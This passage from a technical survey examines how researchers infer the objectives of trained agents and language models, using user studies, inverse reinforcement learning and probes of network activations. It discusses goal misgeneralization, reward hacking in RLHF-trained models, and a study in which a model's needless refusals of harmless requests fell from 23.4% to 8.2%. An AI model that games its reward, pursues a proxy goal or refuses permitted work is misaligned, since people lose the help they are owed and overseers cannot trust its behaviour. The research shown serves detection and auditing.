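In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested counterfactual explanations, which show how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, if Pacman avoids the shortest route to a pill but takes it in an altered image with a ghost removed, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost. The researchers used an image generator to produce such images for three agents, one trained on the ordinary game score, one on a reward for power pills only, and one on a reward for every step it survived.

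Participants saw five moments of play from each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of 3 points, the 28 who saw counterfactual images from an older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw counterfactual images from the new method averaged 1.65.

Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. So even a correct account of an agent's goal may not be enough to decide where to use it.

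The new method's altered screens were also unreliable. When the researchers fed them back to the Pacman agents, the agents switched to the intended action in only 46% to 59% of cases.

### Where the correct answers came from

To score an answer, researchers have to decide what the agent's goal or strategy really is. They did this in several ways.

| Study | Question | Source of the correct answer |
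|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | How does the agent decide? | A list of concepts, including that it maximizes its score |
| Anderson and colleagues | What will it attack? | What it attacked |
| Septon and colleagues, highway | Which reward does it prioritize? | The sizes of the training rewards |
| Septon and colleagues, Pacman | Which reward does it prioritize? | Its Q-values and actions over several games |
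| Towers and colleagues | Which goal does it have? | The training reward |
| Huber and colleagues | Which object matters most to it? | The training reward |
| Huber and colleagues | Which agent will score more or survive longer? | Average results over 50 games |

Septon and colleagues had a good reason not to infer the Pacman agents' priorities from the rewards alone. One agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze holds so many of them. Its behaviour was better evidence of its priorities than the size of the rewards. The Q-values were a less independent check, because the reward bars also showed them to participants. Participants who read the bars correctly would tend to agree with the researchers' labels even if those labels didn't describe what the agent was pursuing.

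Anderson and colleagues gave people credit for saying that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 people who said this, 36 had seen reward bars. Saying the same about the CoinRun agent would earn the same credit, although that agent runs past the coin, which is the only thing that scores.

The problem is clearest for the corridor agent that ignores the coin's position.

| Participant's answer | Scored against the training reward | Scored against behaviour with the coin moved |
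|---|---|---|
| "It is going for the coin" | Correct | Wrong |
| "It is going to the right end" | Wrong | Correct |

If researchers score explanations against the training reward, they will give full marks to one that hides the proxy and none to one that reveals it. A multiple-choice survey would probably not include "the right end" as an option, because researchers draw the options from the reward functions they wrote.

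The agents in these studies may well have learned roughly what their rewards suggest. Towers and colleagues, for example, chose goals that should lead to visibly different behaviour. But the studies did not test the agents in situations where pursuing a likely proxy would lead to different behaviour than pursuing the reward, so they can't rule out that the agents learned a proxy.

Scoring people's predictions of an agent's actions doesn't require the reward function, because the correct answer is whatever the agent does. Participants in *RACCER* (2023) predicted agents' actions with 76% accuracy after seeing counterfactuals. Such a test can reveal a misunderstanding about the goal only in an environment where the mistaken goal and the real one lead to different actions. An ordinary CoinRun level has the coin at the right end, so someone who wrongly thinks the agent's goal is the coin will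 still correctly predict that it goes right.

### Finding a flaw that researchers built in

The closest study of RL agents is *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). Two agents played Space Invaders with almost equal scores, but one could not see its own ship. After a group of 30 people watched a video of each agent, 57% identified the flawed one and nobody could name the flaw. After they saw counterfactual images, 90% identified the agent and 60% named the flaw. A second group instead saw real screens that were chosen for their similarity to the original and on which the agent had acted differently. The share of this group that identified the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, although the drop could be due to chance.

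These two agents had the same reward but had learned to play differently, and the correct answer did not depend on the reward. However, the flaw was in what the agent could see, not in what it pursued. Participants also knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they only had to pick the missing object from a list of four, not predict how either agent would behave in a new situation.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) studied a driving agent that began trying to hit other cars after a particular trigger. This simulated an agent meeting a situation unlike its training. Eight graduate students could request clips of situations they specified, while five watched a fixed selection. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. With so few participants, how they worked is more informative than their scores. Six of the eight revised their first hypothesis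 after testing it, but only one of the five did. The clips came from recordings of past behaviour, so they could reveal that an agent had learned a proxy for its reward only if the recordings included situations where the two differ.

A larger study of image classifiers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), suggests that it matters a lot whether people know what to look for. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training images of one class. The researchers confirmed this by adding the signal to other images and checking that the classifier usually switched to that class, which is a kind of evidence the studies of agents' goals lacked.

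Participants who didn't know about the signal gave the flawed classifiers a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each of three explanation methods, and 4 without any explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifiers conclusively. Among participants who knew about the signal, only those using a method that tests for a named concept rejected the flawed classifiers, giving them a median rating of 2. None of the methods used reward bars, so the result may not apply to agents.

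### Predicting an agent where the objectives differ

No published study appears to have shown participants a set of agents that were given the same reward but learned different objectives, then asked them to predict what each agent would do in an environment where those objectives lead to different behaviour. Some studies have used parts of this design. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants watched a robot and then predicted its path in six new environments. But they knew which features the reward contained, and the correct answer was the best path under that reward. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants predicted which goal a robot would reach from random starting points if it followed its learned policy.

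Researchers could use this kind of prediction with agents whose objectives they have already tested. In CoinRun, they could train some agents with the coin always at the end and others with the coin in random places. Both kinds would collect the coin on ordinary levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents would be even more closely matched, because they had the same reward and training code but came to prefer different objects.

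Each participant would watch an agent on ordinary levels, with reward bars, another explanation or none, and then predict where it would go with the coin moved. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because someone who always answers "to the coin" is right about every coin-seeker. A better one is how well people distinguish the two kinds of agent:

D = P(predicts coin | coin-seeker) − P(predicts coin | right-runner)

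D is 1 if people tell coin-seekers and right-runners apart perfectly and 0 if they can't tell them apart at all. For example, if reward bars raised the share of "coin" predictions from 70% to 95% for both, people would predict the coin-seekers more accurately and the right-runners less accurately, but D would stay at 0.

Reward bars from ordinary levels may be unable to raise D. In the corridor, the two agents have identical Q-values in every training situation, so even someone who read their charts perfectly could not tell them apart. A fair test would therefore include a group that sees charts from levels where the coin has been moved. As with the classifiers, only some participants should know that an agent may have learned the wrong goal.

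Researchers also need a group that sees no explanations, because many people may predict "coin" before they see any chart. *Grounding Insight* (2026) analysed 816 statements from people observing RL agents and found that observers seem to equate visible success with learning. Researchers should also record participants' confidence, because a chart would be worse than no chart if it left D at 0 but made people more certain that an agent that had learned to run right was pursuing the coin.

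## Inferring the objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for an agent's behaviour, whereas a reward-based explanation starts from the reward function the designer wrote. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000, and researchers have often used IRL to learn from skilled people, such as drivers, who would struggle to write down everything they are trying to achieve. The same methods apply to a trained agent. They don't require the designer's reward as an input, so the inferred objective could be "reach the right end" even though the designer rewarded collecting the coin.

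The observer has to assume something about how the agent acts on its reward. If the assumption is that the agent always takes a best action, one slip is enough to rule out the correct reward. The *maximum-entropy* model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, allows for slips. It makes the probability of a trajectory τ grow exponentially with its total reward:

p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ))

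A run worth 1 point more than another is then about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the ways to spread probability over runs with a given average reward, this one is the most even, which explains the name. A closely related model covers single choices and uses Q-values:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q_R(s, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q_R(s, b) / T)

Here Q_R is the Q-value an agent would have if R were its reward, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature T sets how often the agent takes a worse action. The agent almost never does so when T is near zero, and it acts nearly at random when T is very high. IRL then searches for the R that makes the observed behaviour most probable, or uses Bayes' rule to give each candidate R a posterior probability.

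### What one step in the corridor reveals

Suppose an observer of the five-cell corridor starts out thinking that "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are equally likely objectives. The coin is worth 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and the discount is 0.9. Both objectives give every action the same Q-value in training, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many episodes the observer watches.

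In the test, the coin is in cell 1 and the agent steps right from cell 3. For an agent seeking the right end, stepping right has a Q-value of 7.1 and stepping left has a Q-value of 3.851. For a coin-seeker, the two values are swapped. At a temperature of 1, the right-end seeker steps right with probability 0.963 and the coin-seeker with probability 0.037. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(7.1 − 3.851) = exp(3.249), or about 25.8.

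| What the observer has seen | Odds of "right end" against "coin" | Probability of "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of training episodes | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| One step right in the test | 25.8 to 1 | 0.963 |
| Two steps right in the test | about 490 to 1 | 0.998 |

Two steps are enough to reach 0.998, but that figure compares only the two objectives the observer listed. Suppose the list also includes the rule "step right", followed with the same probability of 0.963, and each of the three candidates starts at one third. After the first step, "coin" falls to 0.019 and the other two stand at 0.49 each. To separate those two, the observer needs a longer corridor and an agent that starts to the right of cell 5, where only an agent seeking cell 5 would turn back. The CoinRun wall that the agent could walk through served the same purpose.

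### Two kinds of ambiguity

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that more observation can remove from ambiguity that it can't. They build on a theorem by Ng and Russell. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π the same table under the agent's policy. The policy is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

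(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy, so the condition is that no other action leads to states with a higher average value. Each condition is linear in R, so the rewards that fit one environment form a region with flat sides. Watching the agent in a second environment removes part of that region.

Even observing an agent in every environment leaves some ambiguity about its reward, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change its choices. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove it by rescaling so that the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward also fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice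 equally good.

Any constant can be added to every reward without changing the optimal behaviour if the agent never stops, as in Amin and Singh's setting. This doesn't hold in the corridor, where the coin ends the episode. Adding 3 to every reward there would raise the reward to 2 for an ordinary step and 12 for the step onto the coin. Wandering forever would then be worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so an agent that had sought the coin would now avoid it.

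The corridor is an example of *experimental* unidentifiability, in which two rewards fit everything the observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely redesign how actions lead from one state to another can eliminate this ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. An observer limited to a fixed set of environments can do close to the best possible by choosing the most revealing one at each stage. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, and notes that most earlier work inferred rewards from a single fixed environment.

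Langosco and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity can also cause goal misgeneralization. An observer who watches only the training levels has no more information than the training algorithm had.

Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment, but a trained network may not. Some of the gridworld agents in earlier experiments pursued mixtures of goals that changed with details of the level. If such an agent is observed in more environments, there may be no reward that fits its behaviour in all of them, or only one that fits badly in each.

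### Goals and mistakes

If the observer doesn't know how competent the agent is, even unlimited experiments are not enough to identify its objective. Suppose one agent seeks the right end of a corridor and always chooses the best action. Another has every reward reversed in sign, so it wants to avoid the right end, but it always chooses the worst action by its own standard. The two agents behave identically in every possible corridor. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) shows that behaviour doesn't determine a unique split between what an agent wants and how it pursues it, and that preferring the simplest split doesn't solve the problem.

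Nobody would seriously propose the perverse agent as an explanation, but a milder case comes up with real networks. The corridor agent might want the coin and be permanently wrong about where it is. An observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will infer that it wants to reach the right end, while one who allows for false beliefs may infer that it wants the coin. "Right end" is still more useful for predicting what the agent will do, but the behaviour doesn't supply that reason for preferring it.

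Smaller errors in the assumed model of behaviour matter too. The corridor odds of 25.8 to 1 depend on an assumed temperature of 1. At a temperature of 5, the same step gives odds of only 1.9 to 1, and at 0.5 it gives more than 600 to 1. Assuming the wrong discount can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose an agent values a near prize at 5 and a far prize, which arrives three steps later, at 10. With a discount of 0.5, the far prize is worth 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25 at the moment of choice, so the agent takes the near one. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 calculates that the far prize is worth 7.29 at that moment and wrongly concludes that the near one must be worth more. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied mathematically how far an agent can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

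### Whether there is a goal at all

IRL will return a reward for anything that moves, even a planet, whether or not a goal is a good description of it. Whether it is can be checked by comparing two explanations of the system, one as an agent with a goal and one as a device that follows fixed rules and has no aim. This comparison is part of the formal definition of goal misgeneralization. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) developed it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

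Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each candidate agent's goal was either one particular accessible square or whichever square held the true goal on that run, and these agents had equal prior weight. They took the shortest route to their goal, except for random moves at an unknown rate. The candidate devices detected only the kind of cell directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and had a fixed response to each. The researchers scored four kinds of path. A lower score means the description makes the path more probable.

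| Path | −log probability, agent | −log probability, device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens on a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the second path, which looks like goal misgeneralization, from the third, which is incompetence. But the researchers scripted all four paths, basing the second on their maze agents' behaviour, so the table shows that the method works when the answer is known. They did not run it on a trained network. They acknowledge that a sensible prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

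The answer also depends on where the agent is. In the corridor, let the devices be "always right" and "always left", and let the agents have cell 1, 2, 4 or 5 as their goal. Every device and agent makes random moves at an unknown rate, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an agent's run ends at its goal. Two steps right from cell 3 then have a probability of 1/3 under the devices and 3/16 under the agents. With even prior odds, the probability of "agent" falls to 0.36. A straight walk is poor evidence of a goal because a fixed rule explains it just as well and there are fewer such rules. In a large maze, a device that sees one cell ahead can't keep finding the shortest route to the same square from random starting points. This is why the gridworld results are so clear, and why an observer should look for situations where simple rules fail.

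### Rewards recovered from language models

Recent work applies IRL to language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them, and the language model is then trained to get higher scores. Researchers often treat the whole answer as a single action, so they don't need to work out Q-values. They compare the model's answers before and after training and look for a reward that would explain the change.

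Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They tried to recover that reward with *maximum-margin* IRL, which looks for a reward that scores good examples above bad ones by as wide a gap as possible. Their candidate rewards were weighted sums of the original model's internal features. If x is the reward of the non-toxic output minus the reward of the toxic one, the basic loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ranking counts double. On 500 labelled sentences, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

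These figures are weaker evidence about the models' objectives than they look. The method compared non-toxic outputs with toxic ones, so the examples were already sorted by toxicity. A reward that fits such pairs will tend to track toxicity whatever the model learned. The larger model's results support this. Its training had barely worked, lowering the probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts from 23.65% to 22.16%, while the smaller model's fell from 12.38% to 6.71%. Yet the reward supposedly recovered from the larger model was more accurate than the one from the smaller model.

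When the smaller model had been through a poor RLHF run, accuracy fell to about 50%, and Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such a drop to detect flawed training. The drop may well reveal a flaw, but it would not by itself distinguish a model that had learned nothing consistent from one that had consistently learned something other than avoiding toxicity, since both could score 50% against toxicity labels.

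Joselowitz and colleagues also ran into non-identifiability. Sixty epochs of training produced 60 reward functions, and eight of them classified about equally well while giving quite different values to the same kinds of sentence. Some mostly rewarded harmless text and others mostly penalized toxic text. Part of this difference is only representational, since rewards of 10 for harmless text and 0 for toxic text rank outputs exactly as rewards of 0 and −10 do. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because a practitioner can pick the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable for training a new model, but the variety is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the original model learned.

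#### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Each candidate reward is θ · φ(o), a weighted sum of the features φ of an output o. For an output o⁺ from the trained model and o⁻ from the original, the probability that o⁺ is the preferred one is

P(o⁺ over o⁻) = σ(α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

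where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a fixed scale. The weights start from a bell-shaped prior around zero. The data arrive in five rounds, and the distribution after each round becomes the prior for the next.

For models trained to avoid toxicity, the average inferred reward ranked the trained model's output above the original model's in 75.2% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. This is a better measure than accuracy on toxicity labels because a reward can score well by tracking any change in behaviour, including unintended ones.

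Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which is roughly the logarithm of the volume of rewards still under consideration. The log-determinant was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds, although accuracy hardly differed (76.0% and 75.2%). They take the lower value as evidence that the method reduces non-identifiability.

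The volume can shrink while the important ambiguity remains. Suppose a reward has one weight for the coin and one for the wall, each with a prior variance of 1, and the two always appear together. The data then give information only about the sum of the weights. If they are as informative as a measurement of the sum with a variance of 1/99, the variance of the sum falls from 2 to about 0.01, and the volume shrinks a great deal. But the variance of the difference is still 2, so the observer knows no more than before about whether the coin or the wall matters.

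Bou and colleagues' approximation could even hide this. It treats the weights as independent, and in the coin-and-wall example the best such approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01. The difference between the weights would then appear to have a variance of 0.02 instead of 2. Real features seldom coincide this perfectly, but the coin and the end wall came close in CoinRun's training levels.

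A second part of the audit tests for shortcuts. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the inferred reward became less certain on the resulting outputs. The variance of the reward distinguished these outputs from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier's score reached at most 0.58. Because the keywords were added at the time of the audit, the test shows that the method detects unfamiliar text, not that it finds a shortcut the model has learned. A learned shortcut would already be present in the outputs used for inference, and Bou and colleagues expect a reward model that has picked up a shortcut to be overconfident about it.

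They also report that the variance correlates almost perfectly (r = 0.989) with an output's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula for the variance. With independent weights, the variance of θ · φ(o) is the sum of σ_i²φ_i², where σ_i² is the variance of weight i. The features are scaled to average zero, so this sum grows as an output moves away from the average, whatever the model learned.

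The most informative test was training fresh models on the inferred rewards. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. So a reward can seem adequate on existing outputs but fail when training pushes a model toward outputs that no one has compared.

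#### Looking inside the recovered reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, aim to find reward hacking. Their method assumes that RLHF has changed the model's probability of giving an answer τ to a prompt x as follows:

π_after(τ | x) = π_before(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ)) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and this version leaves out a scaling factor. Taking logarithms gives the reward:

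R(x, τ) = log[π_after(τ | x) / π_before(τ | x)] + log Z(x)

Suppose training raises the probability that a model gives a long answer to some question from 40% to 80%, and lowers the probability of a short answer from 60% to 20%. The log ratio is log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 for the long answer and log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for the short one, so the recovered reward is 1.79 higher for the long answer. The term log Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels in this comparison, but it can differ between prompts, so rewards for different prompts are not on a common scale.

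Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. Beigi and colleagues avoid computing it by training a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the original model. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability that a given answer came from the trained model is its exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all five, because Z(x) and the original model's probabilities cancel.

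The R in this formula describes what changed in training, so anyone who reads it as the model's objective will miss habits the model already had. There is also always an R that fits perfectly, as long as the models before and after training both give every answer some probability, because the log ratio of those probabilities is itself such an R. A good fit is therefore no sign that the model pursues a goal. Testing whether a reward network of limited size predicts the model's choices on new prompts can be informative.

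Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models and compared the recovered rewards with the original ones. Rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the models trained on the original rewards 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither was better.

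Their next step resembles reward decomposition, except that the designer doesn't name the components. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features out of a large set. Applied to the last layer of the reward network, it splits each reward into a sum of feature contributions. Another language model, GPT-4o, then names the features from the texts that activate them most. A proxy that the designer never thought of could therefore get its own bar, which it can't in an ordinary reward decomposition.

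In one experiment, the method picked out 22 suspicious features in a model that RLHF had made long-winded. Eight were related to verbose elaboration, six to repetition, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. The combined contribution of the suspicious features distinguished hacked from normal answers across three kinds of hacking, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. In a model that had become over-cautious, penalizing such features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

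A feature counts as suspicious if it contributes much more than usual to the reward on answers that people have already labelled as hacked. Beigi and colleagues estimate that about 100 to 500 such examples are enough, but acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. So although the autoencoder could represent an unexpected proxy, someone has to notice the behaviour before the procedure can identify that proxy.

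### Rewards that people can read

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) recovers rewards as Python programs. A language model drafts programs from successful and unsuccessful runs, aiming for ones that give high scores only to the successful runs. It then revises the programs using the cases they get wrong, and the method keeps the best from each generation. In BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, eight expert runs per task were enough for the programs to separate expert states from others perfectly.

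One finished program awards 100 points if the object named in the instruction is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise awards 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest such object. An earlier draft also awarded 100 points whenever the object was out of sight, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Anyone who can read code can spot that mistake, but it would be hard to find in a neural network.

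The method's failures are cases of experimental unidentifiability. For a task that required opening two doors in order, it often produced a reward that ignored the order. For a sorting task, it sometimes produced one that rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues note that one relevant counterexample fixes such errors. In another task, the recovered reward separated the example states perfectly, but an agent trained on it opened the right door in 35% of runs, compared with 79% for an agent trained on the true reward.

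GRACE may be poorly suited to finding a strange objective. Sapora and colleagues attribute its efficiency to the language model's strong prior knowledge. Given ordinary corridor runs, a language model would probably write "reward the agent for reaching the coin", because game designers put coins in games for players to reach. This prior helps in guessing what a competent expert wants, but when the behaviour fits both the designer's description and the proxy, it favours the designer's description. The BabyAI experts were scripted programs that solve each task optimally, so they had no unintended objectives to discover. The reward code also has to refer to named objects, while the CoinRun agent receives only pixels.

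Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to a trained network to explain it. The network summarized news articles, and its reward included ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary. They used *adversarial* IRL, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's outputs from those of a novice, while the novice learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator's score is the inferred reward. Possessive words such as "whose" had the highest average score across thousands of summaries, and they concluded that the model favours pronouns over nouns.

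This explanation isn't framed in the designer's terms, but there is little reason to trust it. The novice trained on the inferred reward scored 14.21 on ROUGE-1, compared with 42.80 for the expert. Xie and colleagues consider this the usual level of performance for IRL and argue that the discriminator is still informative. The difficulty of training the novice may explain part of the gap. Still, a reward that produces such different summaries can't be a good account of what the expert was doing until someone shows that better training would close the gap.

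### Choosing what to compare the answer with

| Study | Source of the behaviour | Main checks on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Models trained against a toxicity classifier | Toxicity labels; toxicity of a retrained model |
| Bou and colleagues | Models trained for low toxicity or helpfulness | Which output came from the trained model; the training reward; a retrained model |
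| Beigi and colleagues | Models trained on five known reward models | The training reward; answers of a retrained model |
| Sapora and colleagues | Mainly scripted experts and human users | Separation of expert states; task success of a new agent |
| Xie and colleagues | A summarizer trained on ROUGE | ROUGE score of the novice |

None of these studies infers a reward from an agent already known to have learned the wrong goal. Most count agreement with the specified reward as success. That makes sense for checking the mathematics, and for reward hacking, where the bad behaviour does earn the specified reward. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, this measure has the same flaw as in the user studies, because a method that correctly returned "move right" would lose points on levels where the coin had been moved.

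An observer can test an inferred reward without involving the specified reward by training a new agent on the inferred reward and comparing its behaviour with the original's. In CoinRun, the new agent has to train on levels where the coin's position varies, so that it learns the reward under test. If the observer wrongly infers "reach the coin" and trains the new agent on ordinary levels, it will probably learn to run right, as the first agent did. It will then match the original even on levels with the coin moved, and the match will seem to confirm the wrong answer.

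The same problem affects the choice of behavioural model. Langosco and colleagues mention an alternative to the maximum-entropy model that defines the probability of a run under R as the probability that a network trained on R would produce it, but they note that this is intractable to compute. If someone could compute it for networks trained on ordinary levels, a run straight past the coin would be probable under "reach the coin", because such training tends to produce that behaviour. We would learn about the agent's training history, not which objective best predicts its behaviour.

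Scoring an inferred objective by how well it predicts the agent's later choices requires neither the specified reward nor a second agent. In the clearest example from the earlier experiments, Brown and Young fitted preference scores to some pairs of objects and tested them on others, though their method only ranks objects and doesn't infer a reward for every step. An IRL study of CoinRun could test its inferred reward the same way, by fitting it to some levels with the coin moved and then predicting the agent's route on others, including levels with a wall the agent can walk through.

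## Reading the objective from inside the network

Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent that runs past the coin is aiming for the right end, or is aiming for the coin but is wrong about where it is. The two agents move the same way, but their networks may differ. The first agent's network might represent the coin's true position but give it no weight, while the second's might represent a coin where there is none. A researcher who could see this difference could describe the agent's objective without starting from the designer's reward, perhaps even before the agent had failed.

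A neural network computes an action in a series of layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called *activations*. Researchers can study activations by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them, such as the coin's position. If the probe succeeds, the fact is *decodable*. Researchers can also *intervene* by changing some activations while the network runs. If the network's action changes as a result, those activations are *causal*.

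### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Suppose the corridor agent's network has one activation, e, for the direction of the right end and another, c, for the direction of the coin. Each is 1 for right and −1 for left. The network weights and adds them to get the probability of stepping right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_e · e + w_c · c)))

In training, the coin is at the right end, so e and c are both 1 and only the sum of the weights matters. Three networks whose weights add up to 4 behave identically in training but differently when the coin is on the left.

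| Weight on the right end | Weight on the coin | P(right) in training | P(right) with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.119 |

A probe could read the coin's direction from c in all three networks, even though c has no effect in the top row. Flipping c shows this, because that network's action stays the same. Flipping c changes the probabilities in the other two networks, but the one in the middle row still usually goes to the right end. The representation of the coin therefore affects what the middle row's agent does, but it isn't the agent's whole objective.

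### Redirecting the mouse

The activations in a real network aren't labelled. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched for activations that represent the objective in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese, and reported the work in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image while keeping its layout.

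The researchers first looked at the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, and the straight-line distance mattered even when the walking distance was the same. The agent's choice depends on the maze, so neither "reach the cheese" nor "reach the corner" fully describes it.

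A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which a patch of high activation followed the cheese.

They then tested whether these channels affected the agent's choices. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the 11 channels from that run into a run on the first maze, and checked the agent's most likely move where the two routes split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly by carrying the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information too.

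A stricter comparison gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, copying the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Copying 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than they would expect if the channels represented only the location of the cheese.

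The researchers changed one activation out of 32,768, setting one point in channel 55 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well such edits steered the mouse, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the mouse's probabilities of taking each step on the shortest path to a target. A two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, scores √0.36 = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese at the target scored higher than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these channels don't carry.

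#### Where the cheese is and whether the agent wants it

The channels may represent where the cheese is without representing how strongly the agent pursues it. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. If the vectors measured how strongly the agent pursues each target, adding and subtracting them should have had opposite effects.

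The experiments also make it less likely that the agent wants the cheese and is simply mistaken about where it is. When the researchers copied in channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the agent still headed for the top right in most of their examples. The cheese channels can thus indicate a location that the agent doesn't pursue.

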